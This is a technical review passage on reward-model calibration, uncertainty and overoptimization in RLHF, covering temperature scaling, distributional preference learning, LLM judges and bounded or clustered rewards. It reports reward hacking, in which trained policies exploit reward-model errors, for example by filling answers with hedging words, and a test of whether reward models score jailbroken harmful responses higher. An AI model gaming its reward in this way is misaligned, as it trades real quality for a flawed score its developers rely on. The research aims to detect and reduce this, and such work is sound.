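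Distribution calibration is also harder to check than it seems. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong condition above from a weak one that applies to one predicted probability at a time, for instance to all responses with a predicted 30% chance of a rating of 2. The table shows three equally common predictions on a three-point scale that meet the weak condition for every rating.

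| Predicted probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Actual frequencies | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

All three means are wrong, and the response with the middle predicted score is actually the worst. Expected calibration error groups predictions by a single probability, so it can be low despite such errors.

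### Why training favours calibration, and where it stops

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If an event happens at rate s and the model predicts p, the expected Brier score is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s),

and only the first term depends on the prediction. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing such a loss therefore gives calibrated predictions. A single label per example is enough, because the noise in individual labels averages out.

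Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used this property to train language models that compare two responses and output the probability that the second is better. They compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. The first gave 5,000 pairs ten labels each and trained the model to output the average. The second gave 50,000 pairs one label each and used the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the true vote share was 0.097 with the first method and 0.076 with the second. Labeling more pairs seems to help more than collecting more labels per pair, although the training methods also differed. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash simulating different personas, so the vote shares are not human preference rates.

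The guarantee covers only the training distribution. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a choice with a probability, makes this point about proper scoring rules in general. It matters especially for reward models, because training the policy changes which responses they score. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated on 99% of responses, but gives each of the remaining 1% a 90% chance of being good when only 10% of them are. The average calibration error over all responses is 0.008. If the policy learns to write only responses of the second type, the error rises to 0.8, even though the reward model hasn't changed. A categorical head trained with cross-entropy has the same weakness.

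### Measurements on Bradley-Terry reward models

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, turns the four scores into probabilities:

P(response i is best) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j).

(Their appendix omits the exponentials from this formula, presumably by mistake, since without them negative scores would produce negative probabilities.) They pooled the probabilities for all four positions, sorted them into ten confidence groups and computed the expected calibration error.

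Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation across models between lower calibration error and higher accuracy. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small slip makes the whole answer wrong.

Part of the correlation follows from the measure. Suppose a model always puts nearly all its probability on one response and is right a fraction a of the time. A quarter of the pooled predictions are then close to 1 and too high by 1 − a. The other three quarters are close to 0 and too low by (1 − a)/3. The calibration error is

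¼(1 − a) + ¾ · (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2,

exactly half the error rate. Among very confident models, calibration error therefore ranks models in the same order as accuracy and provides no further information. At the other extreme, a model that gives every response a probability of 0.25 has no calibration error at all.

The study left out two reward models trained with quantile regression because their outputs are not Plackett-Luce scores. A quantile model predicts ratings on the annotators' scale, where a one-point difference does not imply exp(1)-to-1 odds of winning. If the same annotators had used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4, the Plackett-Luce formula would give far more extreme probabilities for the same judgements. The right test for a quantile model is whether 10% of ratings fall below its predicted 10% quantile. The study's measurements therefore can't settle whether scalar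 or distributional reward models are better calibrated. A fair comparison of their preference predictions would first have to fit a conversion from score differences to probabilities for each model.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, also measured preference calibration. Its reward models were built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, all the methods had a calibration error below 0.1. However, the researchers chose their training settings partly by requiring an error below 0.05 on validation data, so these models may be better calibrated than usual. The smaller models also gave many probabilities near 0.5, which adds little to the measured error. The test counts each pair in both orders, so a model that always outputs 0.5 would again score perfectly.

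Both benchmarks have one verified best response per prompt. They measure whether a model's confidence matches its chance of picking that response, not whether it matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A model that correctly predicts that 70% of annotators prefer a response would look underconfident on a benchmark where the response most annotators prefer is always the verified best one.

### What rescaling repairs

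Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the score difference d by a positive constant T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out comparisons, so the predicted probability becomes σ(d/T) and the order of the responses stays the same. If a model predicts 88% on pairs where annotators agree with it only 73% of the time, T = 2 lowers the prediction to 73%, since σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(1) = 0.73.

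Li and colleagues tried this on the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B gives to the two possible verdicts. The calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083, while agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. They write that their own training method beat such corrections on every measure, but for this model its lowest calibration error was 0.088, slightly worse than 0.083. Training did better on the Brier score (0.095 against 0.122) because it raised agreement to 87.1%.

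The repair matters less for policy training. In the KL-penalized objective, dividing every score by T has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by T, and GRPO's standardization cancels the division. Calibrated preferences mainly help people who need to interpret the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer before using reward scores to block unsafe answers or to route questions between models. Such a layer would have to convert single scores, but Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant free for each prompt, so the same score can stand for different quality on different prompts.

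Some distortions need a more flexible curve than one temperature can provide. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function from scores to observed success rates. All scores on the same flat segment of that function get the same output, so isotonic regression is also a form of post-hoc discretization and creates ties. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses it as a baseline for process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution.

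None of these curves can fix errors that depend on more than the score. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that a shared temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on one data source and underconfident on another. Rounding also limits recalibration. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers. The other options are then rounded to zero, and dividing the logarithm of zero by any temperature leaves it at minus infinity, so temperature scaling can't recover their original probabilities.

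With a categorical head, temperature scaling can change the ranking of responses. Suppose response A has a probability of 0.16 for a rating of 1 and 0.84 for a rating of 3, while response B has 0.36 for a 2 and 0.64 for a 3. Their means are 2.68 and 2.64, so A ranks higher. At T = 2, the means become 2.39 and 2.57, and B ranks higher, although the most likely rating is still 3 for both. Developers who use the mean rating as the reward should therefore recheck accuracy after temperature scaling, a step that scalar reward models don't need.

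### Hidden context

Even a perfectly calibrated spread needs interpretation. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model therefore learns to score that information low, even though the few students who need it lose much more than the others gain.

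Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average probability of winning, which corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule gives annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can mark B below a worse response C, which lowers B's average. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovering it is possible if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response.

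A small experiment shows how much a ranking by average utility can differ from one by average probability of winning. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility is a if a is below 0.8. Otherwise, a hidden coin flip sets its utility to either 2a or 0, so the average utility is always a. The average probability of winning is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and (a + 0.1)/2 from 0.8 upwards, so an alternative with an average utility of 0.9 ties with one at 0.4 when ranked by probability of winning. The scores from standard training closely followed this pattern.

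Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one number. The Gaussian variant outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and uses the win probability formula for normal distributions from the previous section. The categorical variant outputs probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utilities. Its loss is the same as OPRM's, except that a tie counts as half a win. In the coin-flip experiment, both the predicted distributions and the true utilities were spread out only above 0.8.

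This spread reflects disagreement about which response is better, and annotators can agree on that while giving very different ratings. If half of them rate two responses 1 and 2 and the other half rate them 4 and 5, every comparison has the same winner, so the data give no reason for the two predicted distributions to overlap.

### The jailbreak experiment

The main test used a public data set of conversations in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion used for each comparison, so the criterion is hidden context. Each test pair had one safe and one harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the reward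 model's agreement with annotators on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Gaussian, mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
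| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Learning a distribution helped only when responses were scored by their 1% quantile, the utility that a response falls below 1% of the time. With the mean, both variants scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. On a prompt about cutting down a stop sign, for example, the harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider distribution, so its 1% quantile was lower.

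The quantile also lowers the score of any response that divides annotators, even a harmless one. Helpfulness accuracy barely changed, which suggests that this effect was small on ordinary prompts. The experiment only scored fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy, which might learn to produce harmful responses with a narrow predicted distribution.

To measure hidden context across a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

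r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[s²]),

where μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation of each response. A low value means that much of the variation in utility comes from hidden context. For the Gaussian variant, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The theory predicts the drop on the combined data, and it appears in both variants. The levels of r² are much less meaningful. On the helpfulness data, hidden context would account for 11% of the variance under one variant and 37% under the other. Because the comparisons are within a prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can also change Var(μ) without changing any prediction. A developer can therefore use r² to flag a mixture of criteria when comparing similar models, but not to measure the absolute share of disagreement.

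### What the spread leaves out

When the outcome is 0 or 1, a prediction with mean p has variance p(1 − p), whatever type of head the model uses, so a critic's score of 0.5 always comes with a standard deviation of 0.5. That score might describe a partial solution from which half the continuations succeed, or many finished solutions, half of them right, that the critic can't tell apart. More training could resolve the uncertainty in the second case but not the first, and the predicted distribution is the same in both. Sampling several continuations from one partial solution would distinguish the two cases.

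The target encoding also adds spread of its own. With HL-Gauss and wide enough margins, the variance of the ideal prediction is approximately

Var(labels) + σ² + Δ²/12,

where σ is the smoothing and Δ the bin width. For ratings from 1 to 5 with one bin per rating and σ = 0.75, a response that every annotator rates 3 still gets a standard deviation of about 0.8. With the 101 narrow bins in *Start Classifying*, the added standard deviation is only about 0.01. Two-hot encoding adds nothing when a label falls on a bin centre and up to Δ²/4 when it falls halfway between two, so the added variance depends on the label. A developer who wants to use the spread should subtract these amounts or use bins narrow enough to make them negligible.

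A more serious limit is that the spread doesn't show how much the model has learned about a type of response. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their method does not estimate uncertainty due to limited data, and that its distributions stay wide even with infinite data where annotators disagree. A softmax can also output a narrow distribution for a response unlike anything in the training data, which is more dangerous for policy training. If a new type of response stretches the difference between two logits from 1 to 5, the model's confidence in the higher one rises from 73% to 99% without any evidence that it should. Cross-entropy penalizes such overconfidence only on responses that occur in training.

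Estimating this doubt requires a range of models that fit the data. The usual method, an ensemble, trains several heads or networks and measures how much their scores differ. For categorical heads, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each head + variance of the heads' means.

Suppose two heads both predict that half the annotators will rate a response 1 and half will rate it 5. The variance within each head is 4, and the variance between their means is 0. If one head instead predicts that everyone will give a 1 and the other that everyone will give a 5, the variance within each head is 0 and the variance between their means is 4. The averaged distribution is the same in both cases, but only the second suggests that the ensemble lacks data.

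Ensembles of Bradley-Terry models need an extra precaution, which *RewardUQ* says developers often overlook. Two heads can make the same prediction for every comparison while one gives scores 10 points higher, so the standard deviation of their scores is 7.1 on every response even though their preferences are identical. *RewardUQ* avoids this with a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

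*RewardUQ* also tests a cheaper method that treats the weights of a single linear head as uncertain. For a response with features z, the estimated uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is large in directions in which the training pairs did not differ. The formula does not depend on which response the annotators chose, so disagreement has no effect on it, whereas in distributional preference learning disagreement is exactly what widens the distribution.

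This method scored best in most settings. Starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs mattered more than the choice of method, at least when the rest of the network stayed fixed. The tests measured how well the uncertainty estimates flagged wrong predictions, not whether lowering the reward where uncertainty is high leads to a better policy.

### The distributions of language-model judges

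A general-purpose language model can also judge responses without any reward training. It rates a response to a prompt, and its probabilities for the possible rating tokens form a distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges from 2024 with and without a brief written explanation before the rating. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench when rating from 1 to 9, with a tie counted as half a point.

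| Judge | Most likely rating, explanation first | Mean rating, explanation first | Most likely rating, no explanation | Mean rating, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Across all settings, the mean rating beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain nearly all of the difference. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely ratings were tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right response 69% of the time. Since a tie counts as 50% accuracy, using the mean adds 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 points, which is close to the actual gain of 7.1. Where the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

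A finer scale removes many ties between rounded mean ratings, but many remain between the most likely ratings. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, the share of ties between Llama's rounded means fell from 26% to 7%, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.5%. The most likely ratings still tied on 24% of pairs. Language models tend to give round numbers. After an explanation, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them. Several peaks in such a distribution may therefore reflect this tendency rather than uncertainty about the right rating.

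Cautious decoding, which subtracts a measure of downside spread from the mean, raised accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o. The gain was far smaller than in the jailbreak experiment, where the training data contained two conflicting criteria.

#### Reasoning before the rating

Asking for an explanation first narrowed the distributions. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. When judges scored each response and Wang and colleagues took the mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

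Once the judge has written an explanation, its rating depends on that explanation, so the narrowing does not show that the question was settled. In another sample, the judge might have argued the opposite and given an equally confident but different rating. The spread after a single explanation therefore leaves out the variation between explanations. Wang and colleagues did not test whether averaging over many explanations would restore it.

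Reasoning can still help. The smaller judges usually did better with an explanation when they had to name the better of two responses directly. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to state its confidence as a number, its calibration error fell from 0.118 to 0.087 if it reasoned before answering. Using the share of votes from 30 separate chains of reasoning as the confidence gave a higher error, 0.137. This may be partly because votes don't record how close each verdict was.

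#### Judges and human disagreement

The spread of a judge's ratings correlates only weakly with disagreement between people. Wang and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 responses with several human ratings each. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the standard deviations of the judge's ratings and the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and about zero for complexity and verbosity. Llama's correlations were lower. A few ratings per response give a noisy estimate of human disagreement, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger.

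The full distribution was still closer to the human ratings than any single number. This closeness can be measured by how far, on average, probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On helpfulness, this distance was 0.188 for GPT-4o's distribution, 0.218 for its most likely rating and 0.221 for its mean. The full distribution brought little benefit on pairwise human preferences.

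Newer models still do not reproduce the distribution of human answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared reasoning models, including Gemini 3, with people who judged how likely various conclusions were. Pooling all the models' answers brought their distribution closer to the human one, but groups of people still matched each other better. The length of Gemini's reasoning correlated at 0.50 with the spread of human answers, so a model's reasoning can carry information about disagreement that its final ratings lack. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges directly to match the distribution of human ratings, which requires several ratings for each training example.

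## Bounded and coarsened scores against overoptimization

Bins can affect policy training even if the developer ignores the spread of the predicted distribution. A score computed from bins stays between the lowest and highest bin values, so no response can receive an extreme reward. If the developer reports only a few levels, many responses receive the same score. Bounds and ties counter different errors in a reward model, and a developer can add either to an ordinary scalar model after training.

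### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock returns, the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

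Their proof uses a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but writes responses with a score above t with probability c/t. These responses raise the average score by roughly c or more, however large t is. The divergence from the reference policy is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) · log((c/t) / F̄(t)).

Suppose F̄(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of responses scoring above t from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is 0.16. With t = 100,000, the divergence is only 0.0025, but the average score still rises by about 10 or more. With an exponential tail, F̄(t) = exp(−t), the divergence would stay close to 10 for any large t, and with a normal tail it would grow with t.

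If true quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change at so small a divergence, so the policy receives an arbitrarily high reward while its responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues name this outcome after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is also undefined, because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β.

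The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have heavy tails. The scores that Starling-7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise a policy's average score much without a large divergence. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35.

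Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, like the normal noise that Gao and colleagues considered, would not explain it either. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a quality between −1 and 1. These errors have twice the spread of quality itself. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects middling responses with large errors, and average quality gets stuck at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the middling responses.)

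### What a bound changes

If every score lies between a and b, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average score can rise:

gain ≤ (b − a) · √(KL/2).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0025 allows a gain of at most 0.035, so the construction in the proof no longer works. The bound has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer applies a bounded function only to the average score, rare extreme responses can still push the result close to its maximum.

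A bound does not correct the order in which the reward model ranks responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain nonsensical response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it 1, the highest score allowed, and everything else 0.5. The optimal policy writes the nonsense 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.05. An unbounded model could have given the same response a 5, and the optimal policy would then write it almost every time at either setting. The bound gives the developer some room to limit the effect of the error with the KL penalty, but the policy can still exploit it.

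Bounds can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. If the developer clips that reward, the agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores spread out

A scalar head's output is unbounded, and the Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, training can lower the loss further just by scaling up the scores.

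Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the stretching to the hidden state h. The score is w·h, so a longer h produces a more extreme score. They found that Bradley-Terry training spreads out the lengths of these vectors, and they consider this the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar prompts and responses. They add a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5% over the plain loss. In policy training, it shortened responses by 40% and increased the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, by 7%. The penalty discourages lone outliers but does not strictly bound the scores, since 100 and −100 also sum to zero.

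Ratings can also provide a fixed scale. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two heads on one network, a Bradley-Terry head and a regression head that predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They optimized 2-billion-parameter policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. Even when only the Bradley-Terry head supplied the reward, the gold score ended higher than with a plain Bradley-Terry model. The ratings also contain information that comparisons lack, so the fixed scale may not be the reason for the improvement.

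### Bounded reward shaping

A developer can also bound the scores of an existing reward model before they reach the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare several ways to do this and propose one called Preference as Reward (PAR). It samples one or more reference responses from the starting model and computes

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref),

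where r_ref is the score of a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's response beats the reference. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves for each prompt. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 point above the reference increases the reward by 0.23, whereas going from 4 to 5 points above increases it by only 0.01.

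The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The table gives the length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
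| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Raw score from a model with averaged weights | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed as badly as the raw score, probably because the clipping limits move. As the policy finds higher-scoring responses, the running mean and the ceiling both rise. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but every new extreme shrinks the differences between the rewards of all other responses. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce reward hacking.

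The comparison with the raw score exaggerates the value of a bound, because the KL penalty in these runs was weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the raw-score policy's win rate. They also report that PAR did little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. In runs twice as long, PAR kept its win rate, while the rescaled reward and the averaged model lost some of theirs.

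Flattening the reward at the top does little harm if high scores carry little information. In these experiments, the reward model's preference probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and was much less reliable above that.

PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better, at 84% against 81% for PAR. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works mostly by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO lacks. They trained the critic with squared error, so this fits the argument that large labels produce large squared-error gradients.

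GRPO's standardization is a second possible explanation. Suppose four responses score 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points above the reference. PAR compresses their rewards to 0.982, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.996, but GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the flattening. GRPO stops acting on such small differences only when the rewards are exactly equal.

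### Different scores for equally good responses

Small differences in score would be harmless if they reflected small differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that they often don't, and that accuracy benchmarks hide this because one response in each pair is always better. They measure two properties instead. With ε for the largest gap in scores that counts as a tie, these are

discriminative ability = P(r_a > r_b + ε, given that a is better than b)

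specificity = P(|r_a − r_b| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good).

One of their test prompts is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tennis tournament has several events. The table shows the scores from two widely used reward models.

| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
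| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, although both won a title that year, and scores Farah below Sock, who did not win one. The paper reports a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% for Skywork V1 when ε = 3 and Simona Halep, another correct answer, is included. A policy trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic, which is harmless here, but the same pressure could teach it a stylistic habit unrelated to correctness.

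#### The theoretical case for thresholds

Viswanathan and colleagues model the score of a response as

r = s·u + d + η,

where u is its true quality (0 or 1), s and d are constants, and η is an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The error is a fixed property of each response, so a policy can learn to exploit it. Good responses always score higher than bad ones in this model. If ε is measured in units of s, then for values between 0 and 1

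discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

At ε = 0, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero, so their average is 0.5. The average peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3, where the two values are 7/9 and 8/9. A single threshold halfway between the two quality levels does better. It gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0, so both measures equal 1.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions that errors are never large enough for the scores of good and bad responses to overlap, that quality has only two levels, and that the threshold is in exactly the right place. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which allow overlap. If the two quality levels are two standard deviations apart, the raw score ranks a good response above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8%. With a threshold halfway between the levels, the good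 response wins 71% of comparisons, ties 27% and loses 2.5%. Two equally good responses tie 73% of the time instead of almost never.

They prove that the average of the two measures still favours the threshold for every ε below 1. Whether an equal-weighted average is the right criterion depends on the training data. If the policy's responses to a prompt usually differ in quality, the lost wins matter more than the extra ties.

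### Reward clustering

In practice the right thresholds are unknown, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of sampled responses. Their algorithm, reward clustering, first runs the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The standard deviation of the resulting scores, σ_i, serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty about response i. For responses i and j, whose scores differ by δ, the algorithm then computes the probability that the difference is smaller than a preset value Δ:

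P(|r_i − r_j| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − δ)/v) − Φ((−Δ − δ)/v), with v = √(σ_i² + σ_j²).

Next it merges responses into clusters, starting with the most similar. It uses complete linkage, which merges two clusters only if every pair of responses in the new cluster has a probability above a second preset value, p*. Finally, it ranks the clusters by mean score and uses each cluster's rank as the reward for its responses.

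For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. With a dropout standard deviation of 2, the seven answers in the table would form two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would share the higher reward, and Cabal and Farah would share the lower one with the two wrong answers, Sock and Hingis. Clustering would remove the gap between Djokovic and Hsieh, which should not exist because both are correct, but it would also remove the gap between Cabal, a correct answer, and Sock, a wrong one.

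The use of dropout is questionable. More uncertainty always makes a merger less likely. Two responses with identical scores would merge at a standard deviation of 2, but at a standard deviation of 8 the probability would be only 0.62, too low for a merger. The algorithm therefore tends to keep responses separate where the reward model is least sure of their scores, which seems backwards. The number of dropout passes also made almost no difference in tests with 3 to 12 passes, which suggests that the results depend mostly on Δ.

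#### Results on RewardBench 2

The table compares raw and clustered scores on the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. Two scores count as tied if they differ by at most 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt. Strict accuracy is the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability (%) | Specificity (%) | Average (%) | Strict accuracy (%) |
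|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average improved for all four models, but strict accuracy fell sharply because a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as failure on the whole prompt. Skywork V1 lost only 1.8 points in discriminative ability but 24.5 points in strict accuracy. A simpler method, splitting the responses at their median score, raised Skywork V1's specificity to 60.4% but cut its discriminative ability to 67.6%, so the results depend heavily on where the thresholds are placed.

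Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts, so other settings might do noticeably better or worse. They also don't explain why Skywork V1 averages 74.9% in the main comparison but only 70.9%, barely above its raw score, in the test of dropout passes at the default of four passes.

### Training policies on clustered scores

To test whether ties reduce reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models with a known flaw. They collected correct and incorrect responses to prompts with precise instructions. Some responses used confident language, and others were full of hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, a correct response beat an incorrect one in the same style. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two responses were equally correct and the hedged one won.

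With 20% of such pairs, policies trained on the raw score first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. By the end of training, one of these policies answered a riddle about a casino by adding "possibly" to nearly every statement. With clustered scores, the policy hedged a little but stayed accurate, and its answer to the riddle stopped changing halfway through training. With 10% of such pairs, training on the raw score still reduced accuracy, but by less. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10% of such pairs but very badly with 20%.

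The timing of the decline fits the way GRPO standardizes scores. In the theoretical model above, with evenly spread errors, differences in quality account for 75% of the variance in scores when half the responses to a prompt are good. This share falls to 57% when seven out of eight are good, and to zero when all are good. GRPO scales the advantages to the same overall size in all three cases, so as the policy gets better at the task, more of its training signal comes from the reward model's errors. Clustering can prevent this by giving a group of equally good responses the same reward, and therefore no advantage.

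The flaw in this experiment was artificial, so the researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the four existing reward models. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, about 60,000 prompts, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting. They tested the policies on instruction following and on two sets of math problems. Training on clustered scores gave better results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses in the other 14. Clustering increased training time by about 15%.

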